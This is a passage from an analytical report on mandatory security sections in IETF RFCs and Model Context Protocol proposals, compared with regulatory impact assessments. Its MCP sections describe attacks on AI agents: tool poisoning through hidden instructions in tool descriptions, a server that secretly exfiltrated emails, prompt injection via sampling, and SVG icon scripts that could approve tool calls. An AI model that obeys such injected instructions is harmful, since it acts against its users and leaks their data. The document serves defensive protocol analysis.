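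A threat model would have made the mistake easier to see. It would have had to list the network key as something to protect and a stranger with a radio as a possible attacker, and messages designed for a refrigerator magnet don't protect the key from that attacker. The RFC guidelines' request to discuss unsuitable uses would cover this kind of borrowing. Morgner and Benenson believe different design choices would have prevented most of the attacks. However, the designers may have known about the danger and accepted it because they wanted bulbs that were easy to install. In that case, a written threat model would have disclosed the risk to buyers and reviewers but left the bulbs unchanged.

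### DNSSEC and the gaps between documents

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS. A resolver, the server that looks up names on a user's behalf, can use the signatures to check that an answer comes from the owner of the name. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang, Bertino and colleagues, 2026) collects 41 RFCs that affect this process and lists 52 points where a rule in one document constrains something that another document defines.

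Zhang and colleagues translated the relevant rules of ten RFCs into a formal model, a description precise enough for a program to search for attacks. They checked 23 security properties and found violations of six. When they considered each RFC by itself, the central guarantees held, such as proof of where an answer came from. The analysis reproduced three known kinds of attack and found three new ones, which arose from interactions between RFCs.

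The most serious new attack involves wildcards. The owner of example.com can publish a single record for *.example.com that answers for every name under example.com that has no record of its own. The signature on such a record includes a count of labels (the parts of a name separated by dots), which the resolver uses to work out the original wildcard. Suppose an attacker owns evil.example, which has two labels, and signs a record with a count of one. The resolver keeps one label, adds a star, and arrives at *.example, a wildcard that belongs to the parent domain.

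RFC 4034 sets an upper limit on this number, and RFC 4035 specifies how the resolver rebuilds the wildcard from it. Neither sets the lower limit that would stop an attacker from claiming a wildcard higher up the domain hierarchy. RFC 8198 later allowed resolvers to answer new questions from wildcards they have already stored. Under that rule, a resolver could return the attacker's address for some neighbouring names and mark the answer as authenticated. The attacker needs neither access to the victim's network nor a stolen key. The attack works only if the parent domain publishes a certain kind of signed record that covers the target name, and it can't replace arbitrary existing records.

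Zhang and colleagues tested six resolver programs. The four that use the shortcut in RFC 8198 all accepted the malformed record, but one, Unbound, checked again before answering and blocked the basic attack. The suppliers of all four programs have released fixes, and Zhang and colleagues have proposed changes to four RFCs.

The IETF published all three documents after 1993, so each had to include a discussion of its own security. Postel's rule covers the protocol or procedure that is the main topic of the RFC, so it doesn't oblige anyone to examine several RFCs together. The missing limit dates from 2005 and seems to have become dangerous mainly because of the shortcut introduced in 2017. The 2005 documents could not have included an analysis of that shortcut because it did not yet exist. A security analysis of the shortcut could have caught the problem, but only by checking the arithmetic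 in two older documents. A rule requiring analysis of each older RFC that a new one relies on would fit this case better, though it would also take far more time. Zhang and colleagues had to examine 406 paragraphs to find their 52 points of contact.

### Whether programmers follow the section

Warnings to programmers reduce harm only if they act on them. *A Quic(k) Security Overview* searched the code and, where possible, the public discussions of 13 QUIC implementations for the recommended defences against ten dangers from the security section of the main QUIC standard.

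The table lists the strongest capitalised word attached to each defence and the results for the 12 implementations other than quic-go. MUST marks an obligation and is stronger than SHOULD and MAY.

| Danger | Strongest wording | Implementations that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking a server into sending traffic to a victim | SHOULD | 12 |
| Opening so many streams that the other side runs out of resources | MUST | 12 |
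| Forcing a connection down to a weaker version | MUST | 5 |
| Tampering with signals about network congestion | None | 5 (the other 7 lack the feature) |
| Confirming packets that never arrived, so that the sender speeds up | MAY | 2 |
| Holding many slow connections open | SHOULD | 2 |
| Sending data in fragments that fill up memory | SHOULD | 1 |
| Sending valid messages that waste processing time | SHOULD | 0 (1 in part) |
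| Ending other people's connections with reset messages | MUST | 0 |
| Guessing the content from the length of packets | None | 0 |

The programmers addressed the danger in 39 of 113 cases (35%), excluding seven where the feature was missing. The strength of the wording made little difference. All 12 implementations followed one MUST and one SHOULD, but none appeared to follow a different MUST.

The actual gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers counted a defence only if they found evidence of it, and a program can avoid a danger even if no comment in its code mentions it. This matters most for the reset messages, where the danger arises only under a condition that a program may never meet. Companies develop three of the implementations privately, so there was less public discussion to search. The rule on downgrades is meant for designers of future QUIC versions,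 so a program that supports only one version may not need to do anything. The survey dates from 2023, so the projects have had three years to change.

Even so, the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss. A likely reason for it is that QUIC's ordinary rules also include the limits on streams and on traffic to unconfirmed addresses, so programmers meet them while building the basic protocol. Most of the other defences are advice in the security section, which programmers may not read or follow. If this explanation is right, a threat analysis protects users more reliably when it changes the protocol's normal operation than when it only adds a recommendation.

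False confirmations show why programmers ignore such advice. TCP, the older protocol that QUIC can replace, has the same weakness, but its developers decided against a known defence because it would have slowed their software down. The QUIC standard describes a defence but makes it optional, and only two of the 12 implementations have it.

### Secure versions that few people used

Security sections often recommend another protocol as the remedy, so their effect depends on whether people use it. Adoption can take decades. In 2003, Rescorla and Korver noted that many credit card payments still crossed the internet unencrypted, although the technology behind HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, was widely available. Whitaker and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the secure extensions for DNS and BGP had existed for many years but were rarely used.

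Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, divide the obstacles into practical and economic ones. The practical ones include the extra computing that cryptography requires, the risk of interrupting a working service, and the need to keep communicating with older systems. Attackers may be able to exploit this support for outdated versions. The economic obstacle is that each party gains little until others act too. In DNSSEC, for example, a domain owner gains little by signing records if resolvers don't check signatures, and a resolver operator gains little by checking if few owners sign.

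HTTPS eventually became the norm on the web. Browser makers gave website owners a reason to adopt it by labeling unencrypted pages as not secure, and the necessary certificates became available for free. DNSSEC never had an equivalent push, since most users can't tell whether their resolver checks signatures.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that designers should deal with security early, and apply the lesson to AI agent protocols. The history supports their view that delay causes problems, but it offers less support for the idea that a required analysis would have changed the early internet's design. Its users were a small group of researchers who trusted one another and, according to Bucknall and colleagues, thought strong barriers impractical and undesirable. If the designers of TCP/IP had been required to write a security section in 1981, they might have given those reasons and kept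 the same design. The section would have passed the first two tests and failed the others, though it might have warned the companies that put the network to commercial use in the 1990s.

### Why the failures are easier to find

Researchers wrote about RFC 8342, the battery feature and DNSSEC because they had found a flaw in each. If an author notices a replay attack while writing the security section and fixes it before posting the first draft, nobody else will know. VRRP's history is visible only because the IETF logs its votes and the revision happened to remove a visible feature.

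About four in five of the proposals that Whitaker and colleagues collected had not become RFCs. Threat analysis may have helped in some of these cases too, by revealing a problem that the writers couldn't fix and leading them to give up. Other writers ran out of time or interest, merged their work into another draft, or were still writing. Nobody appears to have sorted these proposals by reason.

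Hindsight also makes the failures look worse. After Dixit and colleagues had crashed a controller, it was easy to write the sentence that RFC 8342 lacked, but it is much harder to judge what a competent author should have foreseen in 2018. A handful of cases from more than 8,000 RFCs also cannot give a rate of failure, especially since researchers prefer to test widely used protocols.

A fairer test would start with a random sample of RFCs instead of known flaws. Security experts could look for weaknesses in each design without reading its security section, and researchers could then compare their findings with the section to estimate the share of weaknesses it disclosed. The sample would include protocols that nobody has thought worth attacking. Interviews with the authors soon after publication could show whether writing the section made them change anything, which no document records.

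## Required security sections in AI agent protocols

Like the IETF, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires security sections, but it has a far shorter history. MCP's public index lists 46 approved proposals, few enough for one person to read. They show what authors write when they have to discuss security even though the published approval criteria don't mention it.

### How MCP works

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it search a mailbox or edit a file, a developer has to connect it to other software. Before MCP, each pairing of model and tool could need its own connection. MCP replaces these separate connections with one shared format.

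The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. Inside it, a client manages the connection to one server, a small program that offers tools. A tool is a single action that the model can request, such as searching mail. Suppose the user asks for last month's invoices. The client has already fetched the mail server's list of tools and given the model their names and descriptions. The model requests the search tool with search words, the client sends the request to the server, and the server runs the search and returns the results. The client adds the results to the model's input, and the model then answers the user or requests another tool.

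A remote server runs on someone else's computer and often requires a login. A local server runs on the user's own computer, where the host starts it like any other program.

This arrangement brings risks that older protocols didn't have. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, which a model may follow as if they came from the user. Researchers call this tool poisoning. A server can also change after people trust it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an unofficial server for the Postmark email service that behaved properly for 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address.

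### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anyone can propose a change by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set out the current steps:

1. The author takes the idea to the working group responsible for that part of MCP and builds a working prototype.
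2. If the group agrees to back the proposal, it names a sponsor, who reviews the text and asks for changes.
3. The sponsor brings it to the Core Maintainers, a group of six who meet every two weeks. They accept it, reject it, or send it back with comments.
4. The author of an accepted SEP writes the new specification text and finishes a reference implementation, a working version of the feature. Some SEPs also need an automated test.
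5. The sponsor checks all of this and marks the SEP as Final.

The template has a heading for security implications, which authors must state "explicitly, including when there are none". Authors therefore can't use the old RFC sentence saying that a memo does not discuss security, but they can comply by writing "None". The guidelines don't list attacks that authors must consider or call for a threat model.

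### What the sections contain

Fourteen of the 46 SEPs show the range. They include 12 of the 31 on the standards track, 2 of the 10 on MCP's own procedures, and none of the 5 on extensions, so they are not a random sample.

| Security Implications section | Number of SEPs |
|---|---|
| Missing | 3 |
| Denies any risk without giving a real reason | 2 |
| Denies any direct risk and gives reasons | 2 |
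| Covers one risk, or a few in a line or two each | 3 |
| Analyses specific threats and defences | 4 |

Eleven of the 14 Final SEPs (79%) have the section, compared with 94% of RFCs in the decade after the 1993 rule. The sample is too small to show that MCP does worse than the IETF did. But three SEPs became Final without the section, even though the template requires it.

One of the three, Model Context Protocol's *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, lets a model see why a server rejected its request so that the model can correct the mistake. Another, Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026), stops servers from asking users for information except while handling a request from the client. This is a security improvement, and the SEP's motivation lists it as one, but the SEP has no security section.

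The third omission is the most serious. Sampling lets a server ask the user's own model to generate text. In *Sampling With Tools*, Chafik (2025) extended it so that a server can also supply tools for that model and run its own agent at the user's expense. Among ideas for later versions, Chafik mentioned a "High potential for privacy leaks / abuse" if users could lend a server the tools of other servers, since someone might approve access to a mailbox by mistake.

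Chafik's SEP and the SEP on validation errors predate November 2025, when SEP-1850 proposed the present procedure, so looser rules may have applied to them. The SEP on server requests dates from February 2026.

About six months after Chafik's proposal, Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, proposed retiring sampling. Van Gent's security section describes it as the most security-sensitive of the three features, because attackers could use it to inject instructions into the model or extract data. But Van Gent's main reasons for retiring it were low adoption and complexity. The section also covers only the risk that retiring sampling removes. Van Gent suggests that servers use a model company's service directly instead, but the section doesn't mention that this would let them skip asking the user to approve each request, a step that a proper implementation of sampling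 includes.

### An icon that can run code

*Expose additional metadata for Implementations, Resources, Tools and Prompts* (SEP-973; jesselumarie, 2025) proposed letting servers supply icons for themselves and their tools, along with a link to a website. Its security section is one sentence: "This shouldn't introduce any new security implications."

The specification text earlier in the same document contains two security rules. Clients must make sure that icons come from the server's own domain or a trusted one, and they must take "appropriate precautions" with SVG image files, because these can contain executable JavaScript.

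To exploit this, an attacker publishes a server with a useful tool and an SVG icon that contains a script. Many clients build their interfaces with web technology. The script doesn't run if the client loads the icon as an ordinary image, but it does if the client inserts the SVG's code directly into the page. It may then be able to read the conversation or press the button that approves a tool call.

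Neither the rules nor the security section covers impersonation. The main benefit jesselumarie gives for icons is that users can see at once where a tool comes from, but the server's operator chooses the icon. The operator of a fake mail server could copy a well-known company's logo, host it on the server's own domain, and still comply with both rules.

The author may have meant only that scripts in SVG files are an old problem on the web, but a client that displayed only plain text did not have that problem before SEP-973. The author clearly knew about the danger, so the weakness is in the security section. The warning appears beside the field it concerns, where a programmer is most likely to see it, but someone who relied on the security section for a summary would be misinformed.

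The warning is partly boilerplate. It doesn't specify a precaution, so two programmers could read it and do quite different things. It also appears word for word under the website link, even though a link is not an image. The author probably copied it with the rest of the field's description.

Model Context Protocol's SEP-986, on the format of tool names, has an almost identical denial, consisting of the word "None" and a sentence restating it. This denial is probably correct, because the proposal narrows what a server can send. It recommends names of at most 64 characters and allows only letters, digits and four punctuation marks. A reviewer might have asked what happens when two servers offer tools with the same name and a call meant for one reaches the other, but that problem existed before the proposal. A word count would not distinguish this denial from the earlier, unsound one.

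### Denials that a reader can check

A claim that a proposal raises no security concerns is more useful when the author gives reasons that readers can check. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (2026), or SEP-2596, sets rules for retiring old features. Its security section reads "None identified" and explains that the policy adds no new messages, login steps or boundaries between trusted and untrusted parties.

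When attackers are already exploiting a feature and removing it is the only fix, the policy lets the Core Maintainers shorten the usual twelve-month notice period, but to no less than 90 days. Users who rely on the official specification could therefore face a known attack for three months. That delay may be reasonable because it gives developers time to adapt, but it is a security implication.

Model Context Protocol's *Require Conformance Tests for Standards Track SEPs to Reach Final Status* (2026), or SEP-2484, has a security section that begins "None directly". The section says that tests of login steps and input checking would help catch mistakes, but that the SEP doesn't require security tests for anything beyond the binding rules that other authors write.

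### Sections with real analysis

The guidelines recommend SEP-2567 to authors as a worked example, and its security section is among the best. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) removed sessions, which let a server remember a client from one request to the next. For example, a shop's server used to attach a shopping basket to the session. Under Alexander's design, the server creates a basket and returns an identifier, called a handle, such as "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model should include in later requests.

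Handles are more exposed than session numbers because they have to be visible to the model. Alexander expects them to turn up in chat logs, in instructions to other agents, and on other people's screens. If users log in, the server should check on every request that this user may use this handle, so that nobody else can use a leaked one. Google Docs works the same way, since knowing a document's address isn't enough to open it. If users don't log in, anyone with the handle can use the basket, so these handles should come from a secure random source, contain at least 128 bits of randomness to prevent guessing, and expire.

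Alexander also found that part of the existing official Python toolkit accepted a session ID without checking that it belonged to the logged-in user who sent it. Anyone with an account and a leaked session ID could take over another person's session. An author who compares a new risk with the old one may find, as here, that the old design was less safe than people assumed.

Alexander still makes the advice on handles optional, reasoning that MCP has no formal concept of a handle and so has nothing to enforce. The safety of baskets therefore depends on thousands of server developers who may never read SEP-2567.

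*URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) builds more protection into the design. It covers cases where a server needs a password or a payment from the user. The user enters the details on a web page instead of through the client, so the client never holds the secret. The security section addresses a danger this creates. An attacker could start the process and trick someone else into finishing it, which might connect the victim's account to the attacker's session. Servers must therefore verify that the same person started and completed the process, and may not rely on the client to confirm this. Because the whole proposal is a security measure, Barbettini and Dawson would probably have written the analysis even without a rule requiring it.

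### Sections that fell behind the design

An author can write a security section early and then change the design during review. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) lets clients keep a copy of a server's answers for a set time instead of asking again. Its 56-word security section covers only the risk that a server sets the time too long, and describes that risk as minimal.

The larger danger is that a gateway shared by many people might store one person's private answer and give it to another. McCaffrey's design addresses this with a second field that marks each answer as public or private. According to mcpkit's *List TTL Migration*, notes by the developer of an independent MCP toolkit, the field was added during review, on 7 May 2026. A security passage was added to the main specification a week later, but the SEP's own security section doesn't mention the field.

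The SEP is also inconsistent about the field. In the section on backward compatibility, McCaffrey makes the field compulsory because no default would be safe, but a comment in the specification text makes "public" the default if the field is absent. If a server sets a storage time but omits the field, a gateway that follows the comment could expose private data to its other users. Updating the security section after the change would have been a good opportunity to notice the conflict.

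In this history, review changed a design in a way that protects users, which is the third test of effect. It is unclear whether the required section contributed, since a reviewer may have asked about shared gateways only to make the design correct.

Dawson's *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (2026) has a similar gap. Refresh tokens are credentials that let a client stay logged in for a long time. Dawson warns that an attacker could register a client that falsely claims to handle them safely. The security section's main defence is a "risk-based assessment step (see Specification)", in which the login system can examine doubtful clients more closely. The specification contains no such step, and Dawson records under rejected alternatives a decision not to give login systems any guidance. The security section seems to describe an earlier draft that included the step.

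### Who can stop a weak section

The Core Maintainers judge SEPs on four criteria, none of which is security: a working prototype, a clear benefit, community support and consensus, and fit with MCP's roadmap and design principles. The guidelines make insufficient motivation alone grounds for rejection but include no such rule for an insufficient security section. Any maintainer can still object on security grounds. In the author's-choice model, though, the chance that a poor section blocks a SEP seems low, and the three missing sections support that.

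The sponsor might also question the section, but Alexander, McCaffrey and Van Gent each sponsored their own SEP, which removed one independent reader. SEP-3398, from September 2026, has since made a working group's backing the normal route, but the guidelines don't prevent authors from sponsoring their own SEPs.

MCP has a Security Interest Group. Under its charter, threats and security-related proposals go first to this group, which examines them and passes them on to the group in charge. It is also meant to produce a shared threat model that individual proposals could refer to. This would help authors considerably, since each now has to decide alone which attackers to consider. Anyone can join, and the group holds a monthly call. But the charter gives it no power to block a SEP, and the guidelines don't require authors to consult it. The IETF's Security Directorate can't block documents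 either, but the steering group it advises can.

Outsiders have filled part of the gap. *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, includes separate security considerations for servers that run entirely on the user's machine, servers with one customer, and servers that many customers share. The risks differ because a leak between users can't happen on a server with only one user.

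### Tests for binding rules

MCP's approval process is stricter than the IETF's in one respect. Under SEP-2484, a SEP that changes behaviour other programs can observe can't become Final until it has a conformance test, an automated check that an implementation does what the specification requires. A companion file must list every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the SEP's Specification section, with either a check for each one or a reason for not checking it. Official software development kits must pass every conformance test to reach the top tier and 80% of the tests to reach the second.

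Such tests might close part of the gap that researchers found in QUIC, whose programmers had addressed only about a third of the dangers described in its security section. A failed test is harder to overlook than a paragraph in a specification, and a lower tier gives a kit's maintainers a reason to act.

However, the tests cover only what another program can detect. Model Context Protocol's rule exempts security recommendations about hardening an implementation, and the companion file may exclude rules about what a client displays. The SVG warning in SEP-973 would qualify for that exclusion, although MCP's rule doesn't apply to older SEPs like this one. Excluding such rules is sensible because exchanging messages with a client can't show how it draws an icon. But many of MCP's dangers arise inside the client or the model, where these tests can't detect them.

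The file also only has to cover the Specification section. Model Context Protocol's *Make MCP Stateless* (2025), or SEP-2575, removed the opening exchange between client and server. Its one binding security rule, that the removal must not let anyone bypass authentication, appears under Security Implications, so the sponsor can complete the file without it. Moving the rule a few paragraphs up, into the Specification section, would create a duty to test it.

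### Client registration in practice

When a remote server requires a login, the login system has to identify the client requesting access on the user's behalf. From March 2025, MCP relied on dynamic client registration, which lets any client register automatically. A user can then connect a new client to a new server even if neither developer has heard of the other. But the login system also accepts registrations from unknown clients, and if it doesn't check them carefully, an attacker can have the one-time code that grants access sent to an address the attacker controls.

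According to Bucknall and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues tested real remote servers that had a login and found a registration flaw in 96.6% of them. Some of these flaws let attackers intercept those codes. The percentage doesn't apply to local servers or servers without a login, and it measures exposure, not successful attacks. Still, when nearly every developer makes mistakes with registration, the feature is probably too hard to use safely.

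MCP's maintainers seem to have agreed. In November 2025 they switched to identifying each client by the web address of a page that describes it, and kept the older method as a fallback so that existing software would still work. MCP's current authorization text also contains firm rules. For example, login systems must check that the return address exactly matches the one registered in advance.

Dynamic registration entered MCP before the earliest proposal in the index, so this flaw isn't a failure of the SEP template. A rule that applies to changes doesn't require anyone to analyse existing features. The IETF's rule had the same limit in 1993.

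### The dispute over launching local servers

To start a local server, an MCP client runs a command from its configuration. In April 2026, OX Security disclosed that MCP's official kits passed this command to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who could influence the configuration could run any program on the user's computer. Every product built on the kits inherited this behaviour. One proposed fix was to let clients start only verified servers, each described in a published file.

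Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. MCP's trust model assumes client configurations are trustworthy, so host application developers are responsible for safeguards. An update to MCP's security policy then made this position explicit. Bucknall and colleagues, who recount the exchange, add that the fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a conforming file.

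Anthropic has a good case for its position. Running a command is the purpose of that part of the configuration, and someone who can already edit files on a computer often has other ways to do damage. The designer of Knock put infected laptops out of scope for much the same reason.

But MCP's own record weakens the assumption. Nine months earlier, Delimarsky (2025) had warned in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that attackers could put harmful commands in a configuration and spread it through links, code repositories or social media. Some clients would install it after one click. A configuration that arrives through a link doesn't deserve the trust that a handwritten one may, but the user's computer treats them alike.

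Delimarsky's remedy was to require consent before a one-click installation. The client must show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve it. The security section acknowledges that users may still approve a harmful command, attackers may disguise one, and programmers may build the dialog badly. These are what Rescorla and Korver meant by residual risks, and few of the other SEPs try to list them. The SEP doesn't cover configurations changed in other ways, such as by an agent with permission to edit files.

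OX Security and the maintainers agreed that the attack works but disagreed about who should prevent it. A written threat model can settle that disagreement because host developers can read which protections they have to supply. It would have helped them more if the maintainers had stated this expectation before OX Security disclosed the attack.

### Other agent protocols

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for communication between agents, whereas MCP mainly connects agents to tools. In August 2026 A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, whose technical committee oversees best practice across its projects, so a common rule on security sections could cover both protocols. An agent might receive a task through A2A and carry it out with MCP tools, and analyzing each protocol separately could miss an attack that crosses from one to the other, as happened with DNSSEC.

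At the IETF, individuals have begun to write about agent protocols that the IETF doesn't control. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, set out in June to supply the kind of analysis that an RFC would have to include. The draft groups reported flaws in MCP servers. One group consists of servers that fetch any web address they receive, which an attacker can use to reach pages on a private network. Syed cites public reports of this flaw in MCP's own collection of servers and in Microsoft's server for controlling a browser.

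Syed's draft overstates one point in claiming that the MCP specification defines no binding security requirements. The authorization text has many, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also has binding rules for proxy servers, which pass requests on to another company's service. These servers must record which clients each user has approved, so that an attacker's client can't use a permission the user gave to a different client. A fairer criticism would be that the binding rules mostly concern logins, while much of the danger comes from what servers fetch and what models read. Syed's is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and it was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

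The US government is still gathering information on the security of AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public input in January 2026 and announced an initiative on agent standards the next month. The initiative has so far supported a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. None of this requires protocol designers to write a threat analysis.

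### Whether MCP is building up a security deficit

Bucknall and colleagues argue that agent protocols could face the same obstacle as DNSSEC, where each party gains little by adopting a safer version until others do. This obstacle grows with the number of users. MCP reached more than 70,000 potential servers in about 15 months, whereas the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. If they are right, there is little time left for easy fixes. Their main examples of old choices limiting new ones are the registration fallback and the objection to verified launching.

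They write that they "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP". They claim only that the conditions for one are present, and they recommend studies to find out whether one exists. They also point out that many attacks on MCP exploit the models. A poisoned tool description works because the model obeys it, and no message format can fully prevent that. Companies update their models every few months, so a protocol's threat analysis can come to understate or overstate the risk even if the protocol doesn't change.

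MCP's maintainers have so far been more willing to break old software than the argument implies. In March 2025 they added a feature for sending requests in batches, and they removed it three months later. They have also removed sessions without a transition period. Before the removal, Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers. Ninety percent did not use session numbers, and only 2.5% used them to store information such as a shopping basket.

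That survey also suggests where the argument does apply. Removing sessions was easy because few servers depended on them, but the stricter launch rule would have affected every local server. A security section that reported how many existing programs rely on a risky feature would give maintainers some idea of how long they can wait to fix it.

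## Whether regulatory impact assessments improve rules

Researchers have graded regulatory impact assessments far more thoroughly than security sections. President Reagan ordered US agencies in 1981 to compare the costs and benefits of every major new rule, and every president since has kept the requirement. Researchers have scored hundreds of the resulting assessments and their European equivalents, and found that many leave out basic information. There is much less evidence that assessments led to better rules, and it consists mainly of individual cases.

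### The steps of an assessment

According to *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig, 2016), US officials preparing an impact assessment are supposed to start by working out how serious the problem is and what causes it. They are then supposed to identify alternative solutions and estimate how far each would improve people's lives and what each would cost society. They may adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs.

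*Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) describes a study of a 1990 law in which Congress required airlines to retire noisy aircraft early. Three economists, Morrison, Winston and Watson, later estimated that the early replacements cost about $10 billion. They assumed that each decibel of noise removed makes a nearby home worth 1% more, which gave benefits of about $5 billion, so the law's costs exceeded its benefits by about $5 billion. This result depends on the 1% figure, since at 2% the benefits would have roughly equalled the costs. The economists also worked out an alternative with net benefits (benefits minus costs) of $200 million. An impact assessment involves the same kind of calculation before the rule takes effect.

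### The bodies that check assessments

In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, reviews assessments together with the rules they support. According to Hahn and Tetlock, it reviewed 600 rules in 2006 and took 56 days on average. It accepted 69% with changes and 27% without. Agencies withdrew the remaining 4% or had submitted them improperly. An agency spent about $700,000 to assess a major rule, and OIRA spent about $20,000 of staff time to review it. Ellig and Fike (2013), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, point out that OIRA's job of enforcing the standards for analysis can conflict with its job of making sure that rules reflect the president's policies.

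More than 90% of the 14,795 rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 did not go through OIRA review. Full assessments are required only for "economically significant" rules, mostly those with effects above $100 million a year. The RFC requirement, by contrast, applies to every document in the series.

The European Union has required assessments of major proposals since 2002. Some departments of the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, resisted the extra work, according to the European Policy Centre's *Assessing the assessors*. In November 2006 the Commission's president announced a board of senior officials to check the quality of assessments. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which also has members from outside the Commission, replaced it in 2015. If the board gives a negative opinion, the department has to revise its assessment and resubmit it. After a second negative opinion,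 the proposal can go ahead only if the commissioners make a political decision to continue. In Britain, the independent Regulatory Policy Committee publishes opinions on whether the evidence for a measure is fit for purpose, but ministers can proceed regardless.

### How researchers grade assessments

The simplest way to evaluate impact assessments is with a checklist. *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (Hahn and Dudley, 2007) scored 74 assessments that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote between 1982 and 1999, under three presidents. It used more than 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an assessment gave a dollar value for at least some benefits. The scoring is easy for others to repeat because it doesn't require judging whether the figures were right.

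All 74 assessments put a dollar value on some costs, but only about half did so for any benefits. Sixty-nine percent gave no figure for net benefits, and 14 examined no alternatives. Some of these gaps would have been easy to fill. Two assessments estimated how many lives a rule would save but put no dollar value on them, although economists have studied that value extensively. Another 16 had dollar figures for some costs and some benefits but didn't calculate the difference. The scores didn't improve much with practice. The average assessment met 30.0 of the criteria through 1990 and 30.5 afterwards.

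Hahn and Dudley suspect that agencies didn't take the requirement seriously because nobody enforced it. Agencies may also have deliberately left out some unfavorable results. Hahn had earlier studied 31 assessments from several agencies that contained enough figures for an outsider to calculate net benefits. Benefits exceeded costs in three quarters of the cases where the agency had done the calculation itself, but in only one third of the others. However, agencies may also skip the calculation when they can't put a dollar value on the most important benefits, in which case the low figures would understate the rules' benefits.

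A high score doesn't guarantee a good assessment. The EPA's assessment of its ozone limits scored very well, although it ignored ozone's protection against ultraviolet light. Assessments of rules that make companies disclose information tend to score badly even when officials do their best, because the value of information is hard to estimate. Whitaker and colleagues' measures of security sections have the same weakness.

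Hahn and Tetlock set the American results beside a similar study of 70 EU assessments completed by June 2005.

| Assessment gives a best estimate of | US, 74 assessments | EU, 70 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 65% | 19% |
| Total benefits | 22% | 13% |
| Net benefits | 12% | 13% |

The two studies used different scorers and standards, and the EU system was only a few years old. *An evaluation of the quality of impact assessment in the European Union* (Cecot, Hahn and colleagues, 2008) found that newer EU assessments contained more economic information than the early ones but still lacked important items. Quality rose with the expected cost of the proposal, and EU assessments that reported high costs were about as good as American ones.

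Fritsch, Radaelli and Schrefler (2013), in *Comparing the Content of Regulatory Impact Assessments*, were more positive. They scored 477 British and 296 EU assessments from 2005 to 2010, using a checklist adjusted to reduce bias in earlier versions. They concluded that the work was not perfunctory and that economic analysis and consultation had steadily improved. In an earlier draft, *Regulatory Quality in the European Commission and the UK*, Fritsch, Radaelli and colleagues (2012) tentatively attributed the improvement to learning and oversight. The Commission's first review board started work in those years, which fits the oversight explanation, but officials were also gaining experience.

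### Grading the content

A checklist gives careful and careless estimates the same credit, so the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, had two trained readers score each US assessment from 0 to 5 on 12 criteria. A score of 1 meant a perfunctory statement with little explanation.

Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall (2013), in *Continuity, Change, and Priorities*, used these scores for 72 rules that impose duties or bans and 39 that govern federal spending or revenue, all from 2008 to 2010. Quality was generally low but varied widely. Spending and revenue rules had much weaker assessments, as did the rules that the Bush administration rushed to finish before leaving office. Agencies also did worse when their outlook matched the president's, with conservative agencies producing better assessments under Obama and liberal ones under Bush. Their summary in The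 Regulatory Review, *Trickle-down Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2012), suggests that an agency doesn't have to work as hard for OIRA's approval when the White House already agrees with it.

Ellig extended the scoring to all 130 economically significant rules that imposed duties or bans and passed OIRA review from 2008 to 2013. The average assessment earned 10.7 of 20 points for quality, and the best earned 18. For 48% of the rules, the agency gave no significant evidence of how big the problem was or what caused it. Only 22% came with thorough evidence that the rule would achieve its aims. In earlier checklist studies, 70% to 80% of assessments described a problem, but Ellig's readers judged that only 42% did so reasonably thoroughly.

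Boilerplate assessments also persisted. The Department of the Interior reissues its limits on hunting migratory birds every year, and it attached an identical assessment each time. The assessment's scores changed slightly because its data were getting older.

### Good analysis that nobody uses

*Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, by Harrington and Morgenstern, surveyed earlier evaluations and found a fair number that judged assessments as documents but far fewer that examined whether the assessments produced better rules. Similarly, a specific security section in a technical standard doesn't show that the threat analysis changed the protocol.

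Ellig could measure only what agencies said about their use of the analysis. For 59% of the 130 rules, the agency didn't explain how any part of it had affected a decision, and for 22% it gave a reasonably thorough explanation. Agencies might overstate their use of an assessment to please OIRA, but they might also understate it because a court may examine an assessment that the agency relied on.

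In *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024) followed 126 of these rules after agencies finalised them. Courts struck down at least part of 23. Rules with better assessments were struck down less often, but only where the agency had explained how it used the analysis. The risk of losing rose when an agency explained its use of a poor assessment. An agency that knows its analysis is weak is therefore safer in court if it doesn't explain how it used it, which resembles the incentive that Coglianese and Lazer described for firms that find hazards.

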